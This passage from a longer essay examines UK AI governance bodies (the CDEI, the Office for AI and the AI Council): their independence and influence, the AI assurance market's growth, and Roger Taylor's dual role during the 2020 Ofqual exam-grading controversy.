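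The buyer then faces the communication problem, because the findings have to be useful to people with different needs. The executive who signs the contract needs a clear conclusion about whether the program works and complies with the law. The recruiter who uses it needs to understand what its rankings mean, and a rejected applicant needs to know enough to exercise their legal rights. A long statistical report would not help most of these people.

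Regulators such as the Information Commissioner's Office and the Equality and Human Rights Commission come last. If auditors do their job well, regulators can save their limited resources for the riskiest or most disputed cases. The CDEI noted that if something goes wrong, the developer may blame the employer for misusing the program, and the employer may blame the developer for building it badly. It thought both might be responsible and would need more guidance.

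### The comparison with cyber security

The CDEI hoped assurance would become a large industry as well as a safeguard. Its model was cyber security, which employed 43,000 full-time workers in Britain in 2019 and contributed nearly £4 billion to the economy. Britain had also written standards for information security and quality management that later became international ones. The CDEI thought AI assurance could develop in the same way and be worth "multiple billions". In the foreword, the technology minister, Chris Philp, described assurance as a "market-based complement to more formal regulation".

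The comparison with cyber security is weaker when it comes to demand. A company that neglects cyber security may lose its own money and data to hackers, so it has a good reason to pay for protection. When a hiring program wrongly rejects people, most of the harm falls on the applicants, and the employer may never find out. The law creates demand for financial auditing, the CDEI's model for how assurance works, by requiring large companies to have their accounts audited, but no general law in Britain required employers to have hiring programs audited.

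The CDEI identified other reasons to pay for assurance, and expected the main one in most industries to be the buyer's wish to know that a system works. This is plausible, but an employer can be satisfied that a program saves time without asking whether it is fair. The CDEI found that companies had so far mostly wanted assurance on topics that could damage their reputations. It warned that this could lead to "ethics washing", where a company pays only for the checks that will make it look good.

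Foreign law was also likely to create demand for a British "market-based" assurance industry. Canada already required its government departments to complete an impact assessment for automated decision systems, and the European Union was drafting an AI Act. Barrance, Kazim and colleagues (2022), in *Overview and commentary of the CDEI's extended roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem*, emphasised that British exporters would have to follow such rules whatever Britain did. They also noted the tension between regulators, who want specific rules to enforce, and a government reluctant to make them. All six worked for Holistic AI, an assurance company that the CDEI had used as an example, so they had a commercial interest in the market's growth.

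The CDEI proposed accreditation as a way to check the auditors. The United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS), the national accreditation body, could approve the organisations that certify AI systems, and professional bodies could set standards for individual auditors. But this system did not yet exist for AI. The CDEI admitted that, without common standards, so-called AI audits were closer to advice because they relied so heavily on the auditor's judgement.

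Accreditation would not remove conflicts of interest either. The CDEI acknowledged that even mature systems of assurance fail, citing the credit rating agencies that gave top ratings to bad mortgage investments before the 2008 financial crisis. The agencies were paid by the banks that sold those investments. A developer that pays for its own audit creates a similar conflict.

A year later, *From Roadmap to Reality* (2022) and the study it introduced reported industry's views. The CDEI had held ministerial roundtables, interviewed companies and surveyed organisations in recruitment, finance and automated vehicles. It found a "notable desire for signposted guidance" and responded by collecting case studies of good practice with the trade association techUK. It later added guidance on hiring tools and a competition for grants to reduce bias. These measures helped companies that already wanted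 to check their systems, but gave other companies little reason to start.

### The five-year forecast

The CDEI wanted Britain to have a "thriving and effective" AI assurance ecosystem within five years, or by December 2026.

A UK government study published in November 2024 estimated that 524 firms were supplying AI assurance in Britain, employing 12,572 people and contributing £1.01 billion to the economy, about a quarter of the figure for cyber security in 2019. Relative to economic activity, the market was larger than those of the United States, Germany and France. Only 84 of the firms specialised in assurance, although an analysis in 2023 had found just 17. *What is AI assurance*, published by BCS, the professional body for computing, attributes about £360 million of the total to the specialists.

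The study also found that both supply and demand were below their potential. It estimated that the market could exceed £6.53 billion by 2035 if opportunities for growth were taken, but a UK government press release described the market as "poised to grow six-fold". Ten months later ministers were using a figure of £18.8 billion for the same year, which assumed that barriers to wider use of AI would be removed. Because the forecast nearly tripled in under a year, it is not a reliable guide to the market's future size.

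It is harder to argue that the market is effective. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, published in September 2025, still called it "nascent" and described the quality of its goods and services as "currently unclear". Independent providers made up a fairly small part of the market. UKAS had accredited none of the organisations that offered certificates in AI assurance skills. Auditors still had trouble getting information from the companies they audited, as the CDEI had predicted. Technical standards were still being developed. Ministers also cited a World Privacy Forum report which found that up to 38% of AI governance tools might use measures that could cause harm.

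The government considered three ways to improve quality: certifying individual professionals, certifying the methods they use, and accrediting whole firms. In 2021 the CDEI had thought accrediting particular services, such as certification schemes, would be a practical first step. In 2025 the government decided the market was not mature enough for that and began with the professionals. It planned a consortium that would spend its first year on a voluntary code of ethics, a list of the skills auditors need, and the information they should be able to ask for. It also announced an £11 million fund for new assurance methods, to open in spring 2026.

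Some of this is now under way. techUK's *One year on* reports the launch of a Centre for AI Measurement, led by the National Physical Laboratory, to help bring reliable testing tools to market. The consortium has also started work, with techUK leading its industry advisory group. But techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap takes its next step*, from 2026, still lists a shortage of people with the right mix of skills, no agreed description of those skills, no clear career path and no professional body. An employer who wants a hiring program audited can now find plenty of firms to do it, but has no good way to tell which are competent.

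## How independent and how influential the bodies were

Ministers were free to ignore all three bodies, but advisory bodies like these can still be more or less independent. Four questions help to show how independent one is. Does an Act of Parliament protect it, or could a minister close it? Who decides what it works on? Who chooses its members? Does anyone have to respond to its advice, or receive its reports in Parliament?

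| | Office for AI | CDEI | AI Council |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | None; a joint unit of DCMS and BEIS | None; a committee within DCMS | None; "non-statutory" by its own terms |
| Agenda | Ministers set it | The chair proposed it and the DCMS secretary of state had to agree | Government set four broad aims; the Office for AI coordinated the papers |
| Members | Civil servants | Chosen by the DCMS secretary of state | Invited by the chair and two secretaries of state |
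| Replies and reports | Answered to ministers | Government promised replies within six months and, until 2021, an annual report to Parliament | Departments were to reply at the next quarterly meeting |

The Office for AI had no independence on any of these counts, and was not meant to, because its job was to carry out policy. The AI Council had little more formal independence. Its members had careers elsewhere, so they did not depend on the post for a living. But they worked part-time and relied on the Office for their papers, which left them badly placed to check what officials told them.

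The CDEI was the only one of the three that ministers had promised to make independent by law, so most of the argument was about the CDEI.

### The promise of a statutory footing

In June 2018, when Matt Hancock was the DCMS secretary of state, ministers promised in the department's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation Consultation* (2018) to seek a statutory footing for the CDEI "as soon as possible". They called this critical to the CDEI's "long-term capacity, independence and authority", and suggested that it might one day need a legal power to request information from businesses, regulators and government departments. The CDEI would start work on a provisional basis because legislation would take time.

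By November the UK government had loosened the timetable and intended to act "at the earliest appropriate opportunity", if it could get the necessary approvals and find time in Parliament. It still thought a statute was the most effective way to secure the CDEI's credibility. Until a statute was passed, the secretary of state would lay an annual report from the CDEI before Parliament.

Roger Taylor, the CDEI's chair, was relaxed about the wait. He told MPs in February 2019 that he hoped to address the matter early in 2020 (House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, *Work of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation*, 2019). He agreed that law was the right way to secure an advisory body's independence, but he did not think it would make "the blindest bit of difference" in practice, because his board was going to behave independently anyway.

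Darren Jones, a Labour MP who had tried and failed to write the CDEI into the Data Protection Bill, asked what Taylor could do if the Department for Work and Pensions refused to cooperate with him. Taylor replied that he could only say that it had happened. His budget also came through DCMS, and he said the board would be nervous if the money became too closely tied to particular projects. He told the MPs that until there was a statute, the board's independence depended on how its members behaved. A minister who disliked their behaviour could appoint different people.

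A year later the promise won support from the Committee on Standards in Public Life, which advises the prime minister on ethical standards in public office. In *Artificial Intelligence and Public Standards* (February 2020), the Committee concluded that Britain did not need a new AI regulator. It said existing regulators should deal with AI in their own fields, but would need help from a central body. It wanted the CDEI to take on this role, looking for gaps in regulation and advising both the regulators and the government. Because the Committee found the functions of some of the new bodies unclear, it told ministers to "act swiftly to clarify the overall purpose of CDEI" and then put the centre on an independent statutory footing.

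Ministers took 15 months to reply and blamed the pandemic for much of the delay. DCMS's *Government Response to the Committee on Standards in Public Life's 2020 Report* (2021) left the main question open. DCMS had consulted on the CDEI's future in late 2020, as part of its National Data Strategy. In the response, published on 19 May 2021, it wrote that advice "will go to ministers" in April 2021, although April had already passed.

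On the search for gaps in regulation, DCMS pointed to a forum that three regulators had formed to coordinate their work on digital markets, and to the larger regulators' group that was also handling the bias review. This gave much of the job to the regulators themselves, who were not obviously ready for it. When the Committee asked regulators about AI in November 2020, most said they were in the very early stages of thinking about it, and some said regulating it was beyond their scope. There was a good case for having an outsider look for gaps, because a gap is often a subject that every regulator thinks belongs to somebody else.

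On 10 September 2021, twelve days before the National AI Strategy, John Whittingdale, the minister for media and data, said in a government statement to Parliament that there were no plans to put the CDEI on a statutory footing "at this time". The CDEI would no longer report to Parliament separately from DCMS, and its primary role would now be to put the government's data and AI policy into practice.

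### The minister's reasons

Whittingdale argued that organisations needed practical help more than another adviser. He had concluded from an internal review and the consultation on the data strategy that the CDEI should work with partners to test ways of using data responsibly and remove obstacles to innovation. It was already running pilots in areas such as social care, transport and recruitment. He said its status as an expert committee was "adequate" for that kind of work.

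Ministers had promised the CDEI a statute to protect its independent advice, including advice they might not like. It did not need an Act of Parliament for practical work such as helping a council try out a new data system. The Committee on Standards in Public Life had asked ministers to settle the CDEI's purpose first and its legal status afterwards, and they chose a purpose that removed the main reason for changing the status.

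In August 2023 the Committee on Standards in Public Life (2023) told a House of Lords inquiry that the CDEI's functions were still unclear. The CDEI's official description no longer mentioned finding areas that needed new guidelines or regulation, and the Committee warned that this might leave a significant gap. It also thought that most regulators lacked the expertise and resources to respond to generative AI.

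There is a reasonable case for keeping advisers close to ministers. Officials are more likely to share their plans with colleagues than with a watchdog, and a team that helps write a policy can improve it before it is announced. The CDEI had some access of this kind. The *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation Minutes* (2021) show that Julia Lopez, by then the minister responsible for data, opened the new advisory board's first meeting on 27 October and asked to be kept up to date. The board then discussed the AI assurance roadmap, which ministers had commissioned through the National AI Strategy.

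The same minutes suggest that access gave the CDEI little influence. Three years after it began work, its staff still listed raising its profile across Whitehall as one of their aims. Whittingdale had announced a search for a permanent chair, but the board still had only an interim one when it closed two years later. Lopez replaced Whittingdale within seven weeks of his statement, so any relationship the CDEI had built with him would have been of little use with her.

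It is harder to measure how much criticism was lost as the CDEI became less independent. Its review of bias, from its more independent period, recommended a mandatory transparency duty, though it was hardly hostile to ministers. After September 2021 the CDEI was helping to deliver a voluntary version. Campaigning against its own project would have been awkward, which could have discouraged criticism without any censorship.

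### Roger Taylor and the exam algorithm

Taylor's other job showed that a statute would not have guaranteed independence either. He chaired Ofqual, the exams regulator for England, which has a statutory basis. When he told MPs about both posts in 2019, the committee's chair asked only whether he could manage the workload. The CDEI took two or three days of his week and Ofqual one or two.

In March 2020 Gavin Williamson, the education secretary, cancelled that summer's exams because of the pandemic. According to Taylor's evidence in the House of Commons Education Committee's *The Impact of Covid-19 on education and children's services* (2020), Ofqual had advised holding exams with social distancing or, failing that, delaying them, with calculated grades as its third choice. Williamson chose calculated grades and told Ofqual to keep the spread of grades similar to that of earlier years.

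Schools sent in a predicted grade for each student and ranked the students in each subject. Ofqual's algorithm then adjusted the grades, relying heavily on each school's past results. A very able student at a school that had rarely produced top grades could therefore be marked down. The method did not work for small classes, so Ofqual gave more weight there to the teachers' predictions, which were generally more generous. This benefited private schools, which have more small classes. A-level students received their results on 13 August, and after four days of protest the government and Ofqual went back to the teachers' grades.

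Taylor's critics came from both left and right. Byline Times' *Exams Watchdog Boss Flouted Concerns on Algorithm Bias* pointed out that the CDEI's July 2019 interim report on bias had warned about "biases in underlying datasets" and mentioned unfairness by socioeconomic background. The *Spectator*'s *Ofqual boss's algorithm malfunction*, by Steerpike, made much the same point. Anna Thomas, the adviser to the bias review who later found its remit too narrow, was more concerned about Taylor's two jobs. In *Algorithms and Equality*, Thomas (2020) gave them as an example of the "obvious obstacles or conflicts" that closer work between departments would have revealed.

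Thomas had the better argument, because the conflict of interest would have existed however well Taylor behaved. If Taylor failed to follow the CDEI's warnings, that was an error of judgement he could have made just as easily with only one job. The government had set up the CDEI to advise it on this sort of failure, but the CDEI could not have investigated Ofqual's notorious grading algorithm without judging its own chair. Taylor sensibly stood aside from the final changes to the bias review, but he did so late. The House of Commons Education Committee asked Ofqual 117 numbered questions that September, and none was about the CDEI.

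Taylor apologised to students but denied that a better algorithm would have solved the problem. He asked the MPs to imagine 1,000 students who each had an 80% chance of an A. In a normal year, about 200 would have a bad day and get a B. Without exams nobody could know which 200, so the algorithm had to give Bs to some students who would have earned an A. All 1,000 could reasonably think of themselves as A-grade students. Ofqual had treated this as fair because the overall numbers were right. Taylor now thought the fundamental mistake was believing the public would ever accept it.

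The MPs also challenged him on bias. Department for Education figures for grades of C and above showed that the algorithm had lowered results by 10.4 percentage points for students from poorer backgrounds and by 8.3 points for those from richer ones. Ofqual replied that the final grade was what mattered, and that the gaps between social groups were about the same as in previous years. Both can be true if teachers had been more generous in their predictions for poorer students. Even so, similar gaps between groups would not rule out unfair grades for bright students at struggling schools.

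Taylor left Ofqual at the end of 2020 and the CDEI the following July. In June 2021 he set out his views at greater length in *Is the algorithm working for us?*, an essay for the Centre for Progressive Policy, a think tank. He argued that the algorithm had done what it was asked to do, but that the task was unfair. "The mistakes were made by humans, not machines," he wrote, in a passage quoted by The Independent. He told Schools Week, in *It was painful personally to me to have been involved*, that ministers had set Ofqual "an unsolvable problem" and should have let grades rise and created more university places.

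This is persuasive about the algorithm but does not explain why Ofqual carried on. Taylor's answer to Schools Week was that a regulator should not get drawn into political decisions: "politics is for politicians." Ofqual also had little room to refuse, since its statute required it to carry out government policy unless that policy conflicted directly with its legal duties. On 15 August it published rules for appeals based on mock exams, believing it had agreed the rules with Williamson's office. Williamson phoned that evening to object, and Ofqual took the rules down that night.

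So the contents of a statute matter. Ofqual's statute gave it legal duties it could cite in an argument with a minister, but also obliged it to carry out the minister's policy. Taylor had told MPs in 2019 that the CDEI's purpose, by contrast, included telling ministers when they had done something they should not have. A guaranteed right to report to Parliament would probably have helped it do that more than legal existence alone, but Whittingdale abandoned both.

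### What Parliament and insiders thought

The House of Lords gave its view of the new arrangements on 18 December 2020, in a follow-up to its 2018 inquiry into AI. According to UK Parliament's *No room for government complacency on artificial intelligence, says new Lords report* (2020), the peers praised the bodies but wanted the government to coordinate its AI policy better, and called for a Cabinet committee to oversee it. They also thought it was time to stop deciding what the ethics of AI should be and start applying them. The Office for AI was supposed to coordinate policy across government, so the main conclusion politely criticised how well it was doing so. A Cabinet committee would have brought in senior ministers, who had more authority than a deputy director.

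The peers also had concerns about the AI Council. *AI in the UK*, a summary by the law firm CMS, covers their remarks on the unexplained delay in appointing the Council's members, which lasted until May 2019. *House of Lords Committee Publishes New Report*, a summary by the law firm Baker McKenzie, lists a recommendation that the Council should inform policy in good time.

Ministers replied fairly promptly, in February 2021. The UK Government's *Government Response to the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2021) noted that the peers' message echoed the AI Council's roadmap, published the month before. The fact that ministers cited the Council to Parliament suggests it had some standing. The Lords did not debate the report until 25 May 2022, 17 months after its publication, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI in the UK (Liaison Committee Report)* (2022).

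Insiders criticised the government more bluntly after the CDEI's advisory board had gone. In The Record's *British government quietly sacks entire board of independent AI advisers*, a former senior official said Britain had been ahead of almost everyone in thinking about AI governance when the CDEI was founded. By 2023 the CDEI had worked under four prime ministers and seven secretaries of state, and the official said of the government, "They weren't invested in what we were doing." The official thought the Office for AI had the same problem, and its white papers were repeatedly delayed. A former board member was disappointed that central government had made little use of the algorithmic transparency standard and that the 2023 white paper on AI did not promote it.

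Both spoke anonymously, and the board member had just lost the post, so they may have had grievances. But much of what they said fits the public record. The Office for AI's white paper came out in March 2023, a year late, and the transparency standard was still voluntary when the board closed. Ministers made the standard mandatory for departments a few months later, which suggests that the board member was too pessimistic about it.

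The government's own account is much more favourable. The CDEI's *Championing responsible innovation* (2023), a farewell to the board, credits its members with supporting the transparency standard, a UK-US prize competition for privacy-protecting technologies, and a forthcoming competition to reduce bias in AI. These were real projects, but the CDEI gave no evidence of what they had changed.

Neil Lawrence, the board's interim chair, praised the CDEI's staff for turning expert advice into practical policy and said that their work had put Britain at the forefront of international regulation. He also told The Record that he had "strong suspicions" about the decision to disband the board, and that nobody had discussed it with him beforehand.

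Another member, the law professor Marion Oswald, wrote in the farewell that governments needed "critical friends" and that the CDEI had been one, perhaps uniquely for a body inside government. She added that the transparency standard deserved to be more widely adopted. Her complaint was mild, but it appeared under her own name on a government website, so the CDEI still had some capacity for criticism.

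The department said that the members' fixed terms had ended and that it would now draw on a wider range of experts. The anonymous board member said officials would consult individuals from a pool when a project needed them. This is more flexible and may produce better technical advice. However, the board's members had gone through the formal public appointments process, met regularly and published minutes. Experts whom officials consult on a particular question have less opportunity to raise others.

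Wendy Hall, whose 2017 review led to the AI Council and who served on it, gave the fullest public account of its influence in her evidence to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, published in *Large language models* (2023). She said the Council had advised on the National AI Strategy and had talked a great deal to the Office for AI about the white paper. She thought the strategy was good and still relevant. But by October 2023 she could not tell the peers whether the strategy was still functioning, because with the Council gone she heard about government policy mainly through the press. She believed she was still the national AI skills champion, though nobody had told her either way.

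Hall was defending an advisory committee she had helped to create, and some of her evidence was weak. She cited Britain's fall from third to fourth in a commercial ranking of countries' readiness for AI, which proves little about the effect of losing the committee. She also said that "it is not like everything has stopped", and praised continued public funding for research and doctoral training. She argued more convincingly that the government was now focused on the safety of the most advanced models, and that no independent board remained to ask about skills, education or facial recognition. She wanted a new council with a broader remit to "hold the Government's feet to the fire".

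Hall's account suggests that the AI Council was most useful when ministers wanted a strategy and needed help writing it. The Council could not make them follow the strategy afterwards, or stop them from closing the Council itself.

All three bodies were closed, absorbed or renamed within a few years of Johnson's departure. Hall dated the end of the AI Council to May or June 2023, and the CDEI's board closed on 9 September that year. The new Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had taken over the CDEI earlier in 2023 and also absorbed the Office for AI. In February 2024 the CDEI was renamed the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, which removed "ethics" from its title. The Government Digital Service now looks after the transparency standard, and the AI assurance consortium has taken up the CDEI's work on auditors.
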